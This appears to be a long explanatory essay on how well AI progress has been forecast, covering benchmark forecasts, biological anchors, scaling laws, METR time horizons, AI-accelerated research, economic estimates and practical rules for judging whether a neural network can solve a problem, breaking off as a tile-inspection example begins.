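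The forecast date for AI being able to do every task barely moved between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060. Over the next year, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, it moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. A forecast that can change that much in a year must be uncertain by at least a decade or two.

### Distance in time and type of question

Farmer and Lafond's formula for technology costs implies that forecast errors should grow with the horizon. Measured in years, the errors in AI forecasts do grow. The MATH forecast was too late by three years, and the forecasts for the Putnam and the Millennium problem were too late by about 26 and 28 years. But a forecast that something will happen within four years can't be more than four years too late, so errors in years are a poor measure of how good the forecasts were. The MATH result took about a fifth of the time forecasters expected, the Putnam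 result about a quarter and the Millennium problem about a sixteenth. These are some of the worst misses, so they can't be used to estimate a typical error.

The type of question seems to matter at least as much. Several forecasts about the Millennium problems, made at different horizons, all turned out badly. In August and September 2025, LEAP (2025) asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve or substantially help to solve one. Their median answer was 60% by 2040 and, according to Aigazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*, 20% by 2030. Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In early summer 2026, only a few months before it happened, top human and AI forecasters still gave it a 5% chance of happening that year, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026).

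One surprise like this doesn't prove that 5% was a bad estimate, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20. But the same forecasters were also surprised by AI results on the Olympiad, FrontierMath and MATH, always in the same direction, which is more worrying.

The most accurate forecasts were made about a year ahead, for benchmarks whose scores had already been rising for some time. Forecasters could extend those trends, as they could with the costs of solar panels. They had no trend to extend when forecasting whether AI would solve a famous problem, because the number solved was zero every year until the first one.

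Forecasts about society were mixed. AI Digest's respondents expected about three times as much public concern about technology as there was, and half as much revenue. But Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, and Todd judges that they were right.

### Why recent forecasts were mostly too low

Todd attributes many of his own errors to a change in the trend. AI progress sped up in 2024, but in early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster pace would last. Todd often forecast a midpoint between the old pace and the new one, as many people did at the time. This was reasonable given what he knew, but it meant these forecasts would be too low if the faster pace lasted and too high if it didn't. It did last, so he and the others forecast too little progress. Todd also misread how benchmark scores rise, and he had corrected both mistakes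 by the end of 2025.

Another difficulty was that superforecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened, which works well for elections and wars but less well for AI. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven Millennium problems in 26 years, or about 4% a year, which is very close to the 5% that forecasters gave for 2026. But that rate measures how fast people solve the problems, not how fast they could be solved by a system that can run 10,000 agents at once and had not existed for most of those years. This may also be why the experts did better than the superforecasters on AI benchmarks in the 2022 tournament, although they did no better overall.

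Forecasts from Metaculus, a site where thousands of people predict events, fit this explanation. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions in which Metaculus's forecasts clearly beat Laplace's rule, the simple formula that Davidson adapted. On the 56 questions about AI they still beat the rule, but by less. The margin might be smaller just because Metaculus chooses harder questions about AI.

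Most of these failed forecasts could also come from one mistake, which was not foreseeing the reasoning training behind o1. That training needs problems with checkable answers. Mathematics has many of these, and MATH, FrontierMath, the Olympiad, the Putnam and the Millennium problem are all tests of mathematics. The failed forecasts are therefore weaker evidence that forecasters underestimate AI in general than their number suggests. The evidence is much stronger for mathematics and programming than for, say, robots. In 2016, researchers expected a robot to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant by about 2021, but by Alexander's count robots still couldn't in 2023.

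Researchers also choose benchmarks because current models do badly on them. If the best score so far is 2%, it can rise a long way but cannot fall. A forecaster who is unsure about such a benchmark will tend to make many small overestimates and occasional very large underestimates. Forecasters can allow for this by assigning more probability to very high scores, but most forecasters in Steinhardt's first contest did not.

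### Forecasts that were too high

Some people expected too much. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website that grades famous predictions, had reached a verdict on five by September 2026, judging only one to have come true. One of the failures was a forecast by Elon Musk, who runs xAI, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so we would expect a bad score.

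Todd thinks the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, and that someone who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well. Company leaders know about unreleased models, which gives them an advantage, but they also have a financial reason to make progress sound fast.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors were also too optimistic in *AI 2027*, but by less than they first thought. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the actual pace to about 75% of the scenario's, and Todd cites a later range of 70 to 90%. But the scenario underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn, forecasting a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year.

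Participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in other technologies. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove between 30 and 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. The participants were therefore not simply pessimistic about new technology, and a rule such as "always raise the forecast" would have made many of their answers worse.

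### Forecasts made by AI

AI systems now make forecasts themselves. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in its ongoing test. The questions cover topics such as share prices, interest rates and events listed on betting sites. The institute warns that it last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024, so it has to estimate how well they would do now.

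Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, objects to the comparison. In *Not So Fast*, it argues that the superforecasters in 2024 worked mostly alone instead of in their usual teams, and rarely updated their answers. It also suspects that AI systems partly copy market prices. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

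These results are all for short horizons. A system can appear on the institute's main leaderboard 50 days after it enters. No AI forecaster has existed long enough to be scored on a ten-year forecast, and testing one on past decades is difficult because a model that has read about AlexNet can't forecast 2020 using only what was known in 2010. Alexander writes that AI forecasters, like people, have underestimated AI progress. Good Judgment has called for a new contest with questions at a range of horizons, but if it started today, the ten-year questions couldn't be scored until the end of 2036.

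## Why present abilities mislead, and which measurements do better

Present abilities mislead people most about tasks on which every AI system scores zero, such as the Millennium problems, because forecasters have no trend to extend. Erdil expects most of AI's future economic value to come from such tasks. If he is right, a forecaster who extends every existing trend perfectly will still underestimate the total value.

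### Starting from the brain

Erdil's alternative is to estimate how hard a task is, treating the human brain as proof that some physical system can do it. For any mental task people can do, he lists four things that should together be enough to build a neural network that does it:

- about 10^15 operations a second to run the network, a rough estimate of what the brain does
- about 10^24 operations to train it, because a person has lived for about a billion seconds by the age of 30
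- as much data as a person takes in while growing up
- a training algorithm as good as the brain's, which should take up much less than 100 megabytes, since the genome has to contain it

Developers already have the first three for most tasks. The largest training runs passed 10^24 operations in about 2023. Developers still lack the algorithm, so Erdil asks how much computing it will take to find one. Evolution produced one, and physical limits suggest that it used no more than the equivalent of 10^45 operations. By early 2025 AI developers had probably used between 10^26 and 10^30 in total. Erdil assumes that the amount needed lies between that total and 10^45, with every factor of ten equally likely.

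Erdil expected the total to grow about a thousandfold by 2030, or three factors of ten. If developers start at 10^30, there are 15 factors of ten left, and the chance of finding the algorithm by 2030 is 3/15, or 20%. If they start at 10^26, it is 3/19, or about 16%. Erdil then halved the higher figure, in case the whole approach is wrong, and got a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He thought this was too low, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm by spending more on training and running the model.

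The answer depends heavily on treating every factor of ten as equally likely. If every operation were equally likely to be the one that finds the algorithm, the chance by 2030 would be about one in a trillion. Nobody should believe that figure, but it is ruled out by the researcher's judgment about how searches usually go, not by the evidence about brains. Lin, reviewing an earlier forecast that also used evolution as a limit, added that nobody knows how to describe a set of possible algorithms that contains a good enough one and that a computer could search efficiently. Without such a description, 10^45 operations might not be enough.

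Ray Kurzweil's 1999 forecast was simpler. He put the brain at about 10^16 operations a second, assumed that computers would keep getting cheaper at their usual rate, and predicted human-level AI in 2029. His figure for the brain is ten times Erdil's, but if the price of computing halves every 18 months, a tenfold error moves the date by only five years. A bigger problem is that his method accounts only for hardware and leaves out the search for the right algorithm.

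Erdil's approach also gives some idea of which tasks AI will learn first. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to improve how animals see and move, but almost no time to improve how people do science. Human algorithms for scientific reasoning are therefore probably not very good, and should be easier to beat. In March 2025 Erdil used this argument against a well-known study that treated a need for scientific skills as a sign that a job would be hard to automate. AI's progress in mathematics since then, and its much slower progress with laundry, fit his view. But AI models were already improving quickly at mathematics when he wrote, so he wasn't reasoning from biology alone.

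### How the biological anchors forecast went wrong

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, published the most detailed forecast of this kind. It started from several guesses at the compute needed to train an AGI. One was based on the human brain, and another on all the computing done by animal nervous systems during evolution, nearly all of it by tiny worms. Cotra took a weighted average of these "biological anchors" and estimated when developers could afford that much compute. The median date was in the early 2050s.

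Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, from February 2026, explains why that date now looks about 20 years too late. The main reason was the forecast's growth rate for effective compute, its most important quantity, rather than its strange guesses about worms and brains. Effective compute is the number of operations in a training run multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use them. Cotra's forecast, and a later model by Davidson, had it growing about 3.6 times a year, but according to Epoch AI's data it grew 10.7 times a year. The raw number of operations grew 3.6 times a year, and better algorithms made each operation three times as useful each year.

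GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations to train, and Cotra's forecast was that AGI would take roughly 12 factors of ten more. Effective compute takes about 22 years to grow that much at 3.6 times a year, but under 12 years at 10.7 times a year. Cotra also assumed that growth would eventually slow, which is partly why the forecast date was later still. An error of a factor of ten in the estimate for AGI would move the date by less than two years. The growth rate therefore mattered far more than the anchors, on which Cotra's critics spent much of their effort.

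Most of that error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra expected better algorithms to improve efficiency by about 30% a year, and they improved it by about 200%. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that by 2019 a network could match AlexNet with 44 times less training compute, an improvement of about 70% a year. She lowered that figure because image recognition is a narrow problem that many researchers had worked on directly, and she thought progress towards AGI might be slower.

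Later research suggested the opposite adjustment. Matching AlexNet was an easy goal by 2019, and measured progress can be ten times faster on hard goals, where researchers still have more to discover. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this number than on any other major part of the model. When the analyst John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's version, its estimate for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

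AGI does not exist yet, so nobody can be certain that forecasting it for the 2050s was wrong. Astral Codex Ten compares an old forecast with newer ones, which could also be wrong. The error in the growth rate is more certain, because people have since measured that rate. Cold Takes, a blog that broadly defended the forecast, had also warned that the method "acts as if" developers will build AI by brute-force trial and error, which they almost certainly won't. That simplification did less harm to the forecast than the error in the growth rate, at least in the first six years.

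Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many people now expect. It used single values for several uncertain growth rates. Using a range for each would have widened the forecast and shown how much it depended on the algorithms.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

People who forecast AI progress from compute assume that more compute will produce new abilities, but their forecasts don't show when any particular ability will appear. Researchers call it emergence when a quantitative increase in a system's scale produces a qualitative change in what it does. Jacob Steinhardt, who commissioned the Hypermind contest on AI benchmarks, argued in 2022 that emergence is common in AI.

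In 1949 a scientist suggested using statistics to translate text, but IBM published its first statistical translation model only in 1988, when researchers could store and process a few million sentences. Neural networks similarly did worse than simpler methods when they had little data, and much better when they had a lot. More recently, GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples in its input, though OpenAI had never trained it specifically to do so. Its score on one translation test rose from about 5 to 25 between the versions with 100 million and 400 million parameters.

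Steinhardt's last main example is grokking, a change that happens within a single network as it trains. Some small networks trained on arithmetic puzzles memorised their examples within 1,000 training steps, but got almost every new puzzle wrong. After about 100,000 steps they began to get new ones right, and by a million steps they were nearly perfect. Anyone who judged them after 10,000 steps would have concluded that they couldn't learn the rule.

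Steinhardt dated his four examples to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, and suggested that such changes were becoming more frequent. If that trend continues, other trends will break more often, and extending them will be less reliable. But his examples are weak evidence of a faster rate, as he acknowledged. People remember recent events better, and the examples aren't equally important, since the change to neural networks mattered far more than a few small networks learning arithmetic.

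Some of the jumps also come from the way researchers mark the answers, as Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford argued in 2023. Suppose an answer has five digits, and a model gets each digit right with the same probability, independently of the others. When that probability is 50%, the whole answer is right only 3% of the time. At 80% it is right 33% of the time, and at 95%, 77%. The model improves steadily, but if a benchmark gives no credit for partly right answers, the model's score stays near zero for a long time and then rises suddenly.

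When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for arithmetic, most of the sudden improvement became gradual. They also found that, across a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the reported cases of emergence used one of two all-or-nothing scoring rules. So a score of zero can hide a lot of progress, and a forecaster who measures how close answers are to being correct may see an ability coming.

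The sudden rise still matters, because an accountant can't use a total with only four of its five digits right. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues also found that some jumps remain even with partial credit. They compared models of different sizes by how well each predicted text instead of how many parameters it had. Models that predicted text equally well got similar scores on other tasks. On some of those tasks, including school mathematics problems, scores stayed near chance until prediction reached a certain level and then began to rise. Researchers could find that level only after some models had passed it.

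Prediction is easier when some models have already begun to improve. Meta made such a prediction for its Llama 3 models in 2024. It first used small training runs to forecast the probability a larger model would assign to the right answers on a set of science questions. It then used older models to convert that probability into a score. The forecast covered a 10,000-fold increase in compute and was only slightly too low. But multiple-choice science questions were a familiar task by then, and the method works only when some models' scores have already begun to rise.

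### What a scaling law predicts

Meta's first step used a scaling law. These laws predict a model's error, usually measured as its training loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate this loss. For each fragment of a text, the model gives a probability to every possible next fragment. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the fragment that came next, averaged over the text. If a model always gives the right fragment a 10% chance, its loss is 2.3, and if it always gives a 50% chance, its loss is 0.69.

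DeepMind researchers trained more than 400 language models and published one of the best-known scaling laws in 2022:

loss = 1.69 + 406/*N*^0.34 + 411/*D*^0.28

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of text fragments in the training data. The constant 1.69 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because people don't write perfectly predictable text. The other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. Other researchers later reanalysed the results and got somewhat different constants but the same kind of curve.

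For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion fragments of text, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Making both ten times larger takes about 100 times as much compute and lowers the loss to 1.81. A second tenfold increase in both lowers it only to 1.75. If compute grows 3.6 times a year, the rate in Epoch AI's data, each of those steps takes about three and a half years. If algorithms stayed the same, the loss would fall more and more slowly.

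The formula is useful because companies can fit it to cheap models and predict the loss of an expensive one before they train it. But the loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it is a poor measure of any single ability. Suppose one fragment of text in 100,000 is the answer to a multiplication, and a model goes from giving the right answer a 1% chance to giving it 99%. The model has learned to multiply, but its loss has fallen by only about 0.00005, which is less than it might fall if the model got slightly better at predicting commas.

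### OpenAI's loss record

AI companies had mostly kept these measurements secret. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argued that the loss is the best single guide to the progress of AI, because most other methods only make use of what a model has learned from predicting text. The figures are for pretraining, the first stage of training, and OpenAI measured them on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data.

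For most of the record, the loss was a very poor guide to what OpenAI's models could do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that it hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Over the same period, the models went from struggling with school contest mathematics to winning gold at the Olympiad. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o and o3, two models from the period that had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training behind reasoning models such as o1. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, cites this as a reason for caution about the loss, which is measured before that stage.

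GPT-4.5's loss was far better than GPT-4's and close to that of the much later GPT-5.5, but many users found the model disappointing when it came out in February 2025. The AI publication Transformer wrote that the release had seemed to confirm headlines from a few months earlier that scaling was dead. A forecaster who looked only at the loss would have overestimated GPT-4.5 and underestimated o3.

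In early 2026 the loss began to fall much faster. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the record for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out an internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times faster. This means the probability that a typical model gave to the right next fragment had been growing by about 2% a year, and then grew by about 17%.

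People disagree about what caused the fast period. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) thinks publicly known facts explain most of it. OpenAI had failed to train much larger models for two years while its research continued and its supply of chips grew. When it solved the problem in early 2026, two years of improvements arrived at once. If gw is right, the fast period could end when OpenAI has caught up. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the change might come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of code and may not have allowed for a change in how its models divide text into fragments.

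The acceleration also hasn't appeared in every measure. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggested on 5 December why two capability indexes hadn't shown a similar break. Their hypothesis is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, so an improvement in pretraining needn't produce an equal improvement in the final scores.

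A trend over time can break even while scaling laws, which relate loss to compute and data, still hold. For example, a company can leave its compute unused for two years and then use it, or find a better algorithm. In January 2026, a forecaster with OpenAI's full record to date would have drawn a nearly flat line and been wrong within weeks.

### Why small gains can be large

Benchmark scores are closer to what people care about than the loss is, but they are easy to misread. A typical score follows an S-curve, rising slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near 100%, even if the model improves at a steady pace. Todd blames some of his low forecasts on not fully appreciating that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large an improvement as one from 10% to 20%.

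Converting the scores to odds, as with probabilities, shows why. A rise from 2% to 4% takes the odds from about 0.02 to about 0.042, roughly doubling them. A rise from 10% to 20% takes them from 0.11 to 0.25, slightly more than double. A rise from 10% to 12% multiplies them by only 1.2. On the simplest kind of S-curve, steady progress multiplies the odds by the same factor every year.

On FrontierMath, extending the 2025 trend in odds would have given a better forecast than extending it in percentage points. The best score rose from about 2% to 40.7% during that year. Adding the same number of percentage points each month would have predicted about 70% for September 2026. The odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of about 34 in 2025, and continuing at that pace for nine months gives a score of about 91%. The actual score was 94%. The starting score could easily have been 1% or 3% by chance,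 but either would still give a forecast between 87% and 95%.

Good examples are easy to find in hindsight. The method also needs a score above zero, and it assumes that a perfect score is possible. Many benchmarks have wrong answers in their marking schemes, so scores stop rising before 100%. The benchmark then can't measure further progress, and researchers need a harder one.

### METR's time horizon

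METR tries to avoid this by measuring how long a task takes a skilled person. Its researchers collect software tasks, some taking seconds and others many hours, and pay people to do them. They then run AI models on the same tasks and fit a curve of roughly this form:

chance of success = 1/(1 + (*t*/*H*)^*k*)

where *t* is the time a person needs and *k* is how quickly the model's success falls as tasks get longer. *H* is the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is always shorter. If *k* is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour. These figures describe how long the tasks take people. The model itself may finish in minutes.

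When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best model had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though more quickly in 2024. At the seven-month pace, the best model would have reached a little under three hours a year later. In February 2026, METR's first estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours. The confidence interval ran from 6 to 98 hours, and even its low end was twice the forecast.

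People who forecast the time horizon have mostly guessed too low. Todd reports that most forecasters on the LEAP panel expected the 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and models got there in April. Todd's own forecast was six hours, which still looked about right in October. Cotra had better information than most people, but in August she wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), that her January forecast of the 50% horizon for the end of the year had already looked clearly too low by early March.

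The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. METR had used the average time of people who succeeded and treated it as exact. Counting failed attempts raised models' horizons by 28 to 47%, and a consistent error in people's times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. However, ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, which would change the doubling time.

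Each doubling of task length may not be equally hard for AI, however. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks to check how difficulty for AI changes with the time people need to complete a task. Between about two and 30 minutes, difficulty hardly rose. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in time horizons when models were passing through that range may have come from how little harder the longer tasks were.

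There is also reason to expect the horizon to grow faster. Todd explains in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that a model needs to plan and correct its own mistakes to finish a task that takes several weeks. Once it can do this reliably, a task that takes several months may not need any new skill. If so, the doubling time will keep shrinking, and a straight line on METR's chart will be too low. But longer projects can bring new difficulties, such as changing goals and disagreements between the people who asked for the work.

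METR also has trouble finding tasks that are hard enough. Long tasks are expensive because someone has to pay skilled people to spend days on them. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. The horizon is most uncertain for the strongest models, which forecasters most want to know about.

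Even a perfect measurement would cover only software, and other abilities can improve at different speeds. Planned Obsolescence found that by August, AI was well ahead of Cotra's January predictions in mathematics, with several systems getting full marks at that year's Mathematical Olympiad. In logistics, AI was only about on schedule. It wasn't clear whether an AI agent could organise a child's birthday party, and a wedding for 100 guests was clearly still too hard. Across all her categories, Cotra thought AI was reaching the milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted.

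### When AI speeds up AI research

All these trends describe progress that people made with limited help from AI. If AI starts doing much of the research, each improvement can bring the next one sooner, and past rates become a poor guide. By Epoch AI's figures, better algorithms improve efficiency threefold a year, and effective compute grows 10.7 times a year. If AI doubled the speed at which researchers find better algorithms, each year would bring two years of algorithmic progress. Efficiency would then improve ninefold a year, and effective compute would grow about 32 times.

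That example leaves out two things that could slow research down. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so faster thinking may only lengthen the queue of experiments. Good ideas may also get harder to find. The speed of research depends on whether AI's help grows faster than these difficulties.

The evidence on whether AI speeds up programmers has changed quickly. In a METR experiment in early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, though they thought it had saved them time. METR (2026) reported in February that newer models were making developers noticeably faster. The effect has become harder to measure, partly because many developers no longer want to do tasks without AI. Programming is only one part of AI research, so a company whose programmers work twice as fast doesn't necessarily make twice as much progress.

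The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 moved its forecasts earlier, mainly because of an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up AI research at one company. All its forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development down a lot. Before the update, even the earliest forecast gave no more than an even chance of this happening before 2029. The forecasters now put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at almost everything before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

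This kind of speedup is hard to distinguish from speedups with other causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress in three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, which people could have developed without AI doing any of the research. In a November 2026 addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist applied the same explanation to the latest data. OpenAI's progress on Epoch AI's capabilities index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. If AI agents had added a second speedup on top of the first, some company should be progressing about four times as fast as before. Each company sped up only once, so Anthropic may have benefited from reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

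This is a good objection to using Anthropic's acceleration as proof that AI is speeding up research. AI could still be doing so, because a modest speedup could be hard to see in such a short and noisy record. The AI Futures Project's forecast depends on both the size of the present speedup and how fast it will grow, and the second is much harder to measure. The forecast's dates have moved by more than a year on fairly little evidence, so they could easily move again.

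On the same day as that update, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which gives a different account of what will limit AI. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and think it may automate AI research, but don't assume this leads to superintelligence. They also see a widening gap between tasks with results that are easy to check, such as proofs, and open-ended ones, such as deciding what is worth proving. If AI research needs a lot of open-ended judgment, automating the rest will help less than the simple calculation suggests. Their main point is about society, where they expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on people and organisations than on AI's abilities.

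### Abilities and the economy

The economist Daron Acemoglu made a well-known estimate of those effects in 2024. As Erdil sets it out, Acemoglu starts with a finding that language models could help with or take over about 20% of work in the United States, measured by wages. Another study had found that only 23% of the tasks open to automation by computer vision would be worth automating at current costs. Acemoglu applies that share to all the exposed work:

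0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6% of tasks

Acemoglu expects AI to save about 30% of labour costs on these tasks. Labour is about half of the total cost, so the total saving is about 15%. Multiplying 4.6% by 15% gives his result, a gain of 0.7% over ten years. Erdil gets 0.8%, because a 15% lower cost lets the same money buy 17.6% more.

Erdil considers this a reasonable estimate for a technology like the language models of 2024 but better. He objects that the 20% and the 23% describe what AI could do, and what it cost, when the studies were written. Both are likely to change over ten years. If AI could do 60% of the work by 2034, and 70% of that were worth automating, the same calculation would give a gain of about 7%, even with no increase in the saving on each task. These numbers are invented, and the calculation is less reliable for large changes, but the estimate clearly depends heavily on the two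 shares.

The best argument for Acemoglu's small number is that people are slow to use what AI can already do. In a December 2024 essay that Willison (2024) quoted on his blog, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that applications were far behind AI's abilities, partly because AI was unreliable. If an AI agent orders the right food 80% of the time, someone still has to check every order, so the agent saves little work. Developers also have to fix such problems separately for each application. Companies then need to reorganise their work, and in fields such as medicine they also need permission.

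Evidence since 2024 partly supports each side. Todd found no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, despite far more AI progress than most forecasters expected. But adoption was faster than expected too. Most forecasters thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7%. That is already more than the 4.6% of tasks Acemoglu expected to become cheaper in ten years, though AI assistance may cut the cost of a task by much less than 15%. Even if it cut the cost of every assisted task by 15%, the total gain would be about 1%, which is easy to miss in national statistics.

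Acemoglu's number could turn out about right even though his assumptions about AI's abilities are wrong. His calculation leaves out the tasks AI will learn to do by 2034, which makes his estimate too low, and the years organisations may take to change how they work, which makes it too high.

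## How to tell whether AI can solve a problem today

A company choosing software this month needs to know whether a particular system can do a particular job with the company's data, not what AI will do to the economy by 2034. George3d6 wrote the 2020 practical guide for people in this position, and used its rules when customers asked whether their projects were "doable".

### The four rules

According to the guide, a neural network can probably solve a problem if any one of these is true (George3d6's confidence is in brackets):

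1. Another machine-learning method has already solved it (almost certain).
2. Machine learning has solved a very similar problem, and the differences don't seem important (very high probability).
3. The inputs and outputs are no larger than those networks already handle, and a person can do the task knowing little beyond the inputs (high probability).
4. The inputs and outputs are of a manageable size, and the inputs are enough to determine the output, even if no person can work it out (reasonable probability).

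George3d6 argued that a neural network should be able to solve a problem that an older method already solves. GPT-2's chess is an example, since much simpler programs already played decently. George3d6 allowed two exceptions but couldn't think of a definite counterexample. First, the network's design may not suit the problem. A convolutional network whose filter crosses the board in large steps, for example, might never learn chess. Second, the older method may depend on built-in expert knowledge that the network would have to learn for itself.

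Data in tables come close to being an exception to George3d6's rule. In 2022 Léo Grinsztajn and colleagues compared methods on 45 tabular datasets and found that on medium-sized ones, with about 10,000 examples, methods built from decision trees (chains of yes-or-no questions) still beat neural networks. The networks usually solved the problem too, but less well. George3d6 assumed that the network could be much larger than the method it replaced, but extra size doesn't reliably help when data are scarce. The rule also doesn't cover how well a network will do, so nobody could have used it to predict that GPT-2 would lose to Alexander.

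Some problems are very similar to one that AI already solves. Suppose a lender has a model that predicts risk better than 80% of its human analysts, and then a privacy law stops the lender from using customers' browsing history. George3d6 thought the lender could almost certainly build a good replacement, because facts such as income and credit record matter more. The lender can check this by deleting the browsing history from its old records, retraining the model, and seeing how much worse the predictions get.

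George3d6 was also fairly confident that a method for finding breast cancer in scans would work for other soft tissues, given enough images. George3d6's rule assumes that the new user retrains the model on their own data, so it is a poor guide to buying a model that someone else has already trained. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospital systems, and the networks did much worse on X-rays from a third system. About one in three X-rays from one of the original hospitals showed pneumonia, compared with only about 1% from the other. The networks could identify almost perfectly which hospital an image came from, so their pneumonia predictions probably relied partly on recognising the hospital. Retraining on the new hospital's data would remove much of this problem.

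George3d6's example of a **small problem that needs little context** was telling apart two unfamiliar objects in 20-by-20-pixel pictures after about 100 examples. A problem counts as small if more than one network design has handled something at least as large on a single graphics chip. Context is what a person knows that isn't in the input. Picking shares takes a lot of context, such as knowledge of a company's products and managers. Predicting a printing machine's output from temperature and humidity takes little, because an engineer would also just run the machine in different conditions and fit an equation. But the engineer might suspect that the machine would melt at 4,000 degrees, which a network trained on ordinary temperatures couldn't learn.

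George3d6's explanation of why this rule works is wrong. The guide suggests that a few million parameters could account for every possible pattern in 400 pixels with 255 levels of brightness, but there are about 10^963 such patterns. Networks succeed because pictures of real objects follow regularities, but some small problems have regularities that are hard to learn. In 2019 François Chollet published a set of puzzles made of coloured grids, none larger than 30 by 30. The solver sees about three examples of a change to a grid and has to make the same change to a new one. Each puzzle used a different rule, so there was never a large set of examples of any one rule to train on. People can solve most of the puzzles without special knowledge. GPT-3 solved none, and the winning program in a 2020 contest solved about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. OpenAI's o3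 solved about 76% in December 2024.

**The inputs determine the outputs.** In a fixed environment, the order of a protein's amino acids determines its shape. Predicting that shape takes about 2,000 inputs, one for each amino acid, and gives about 18,000 outputs for the positions of the atoms. George3d6 trained a fairly simple network on the problem for half a day and thought it often placed atoms to within 1% of their true positions, but wasn't sure the scoring was correct. AlphaFold 2 succeeded at the same problem later in 2020.

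But an answer can be impossible to learn even when the input fully determines it. The product of two large prime numbers determines the two primes, and a 617-digit product is a much smaller input than a photograph. Nobody has trained a network to find the primes, and a lot of encryption relies on that being infeasible. Training works by small improvements, but here nothing shows that a guess is nearly right. George3d6 had a related worry that a network might have to learn particle physics to predict the shapes of proteins. This is why the fourth rule got the lowest confidence.

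### A trial from start to finish

The rules only help people decide what is worth trying. A trial is much stronger evidence, and a failed trial can be nearly decisive, as it was for the engineer whose estimate fell from 40% to about 1.4%. The next example uses invented numbers.

A factory makes 10,000 ceramic tiles a week, and 2% of them have cracks. Inspectors look at every tile, and the manager wonders whether a network could find the cracks in photographs instead. A person can see a crack in a photograph without knowing anything else about the tile, and networks already handle images of that size, so by the third rule, a network is probably worth trying.

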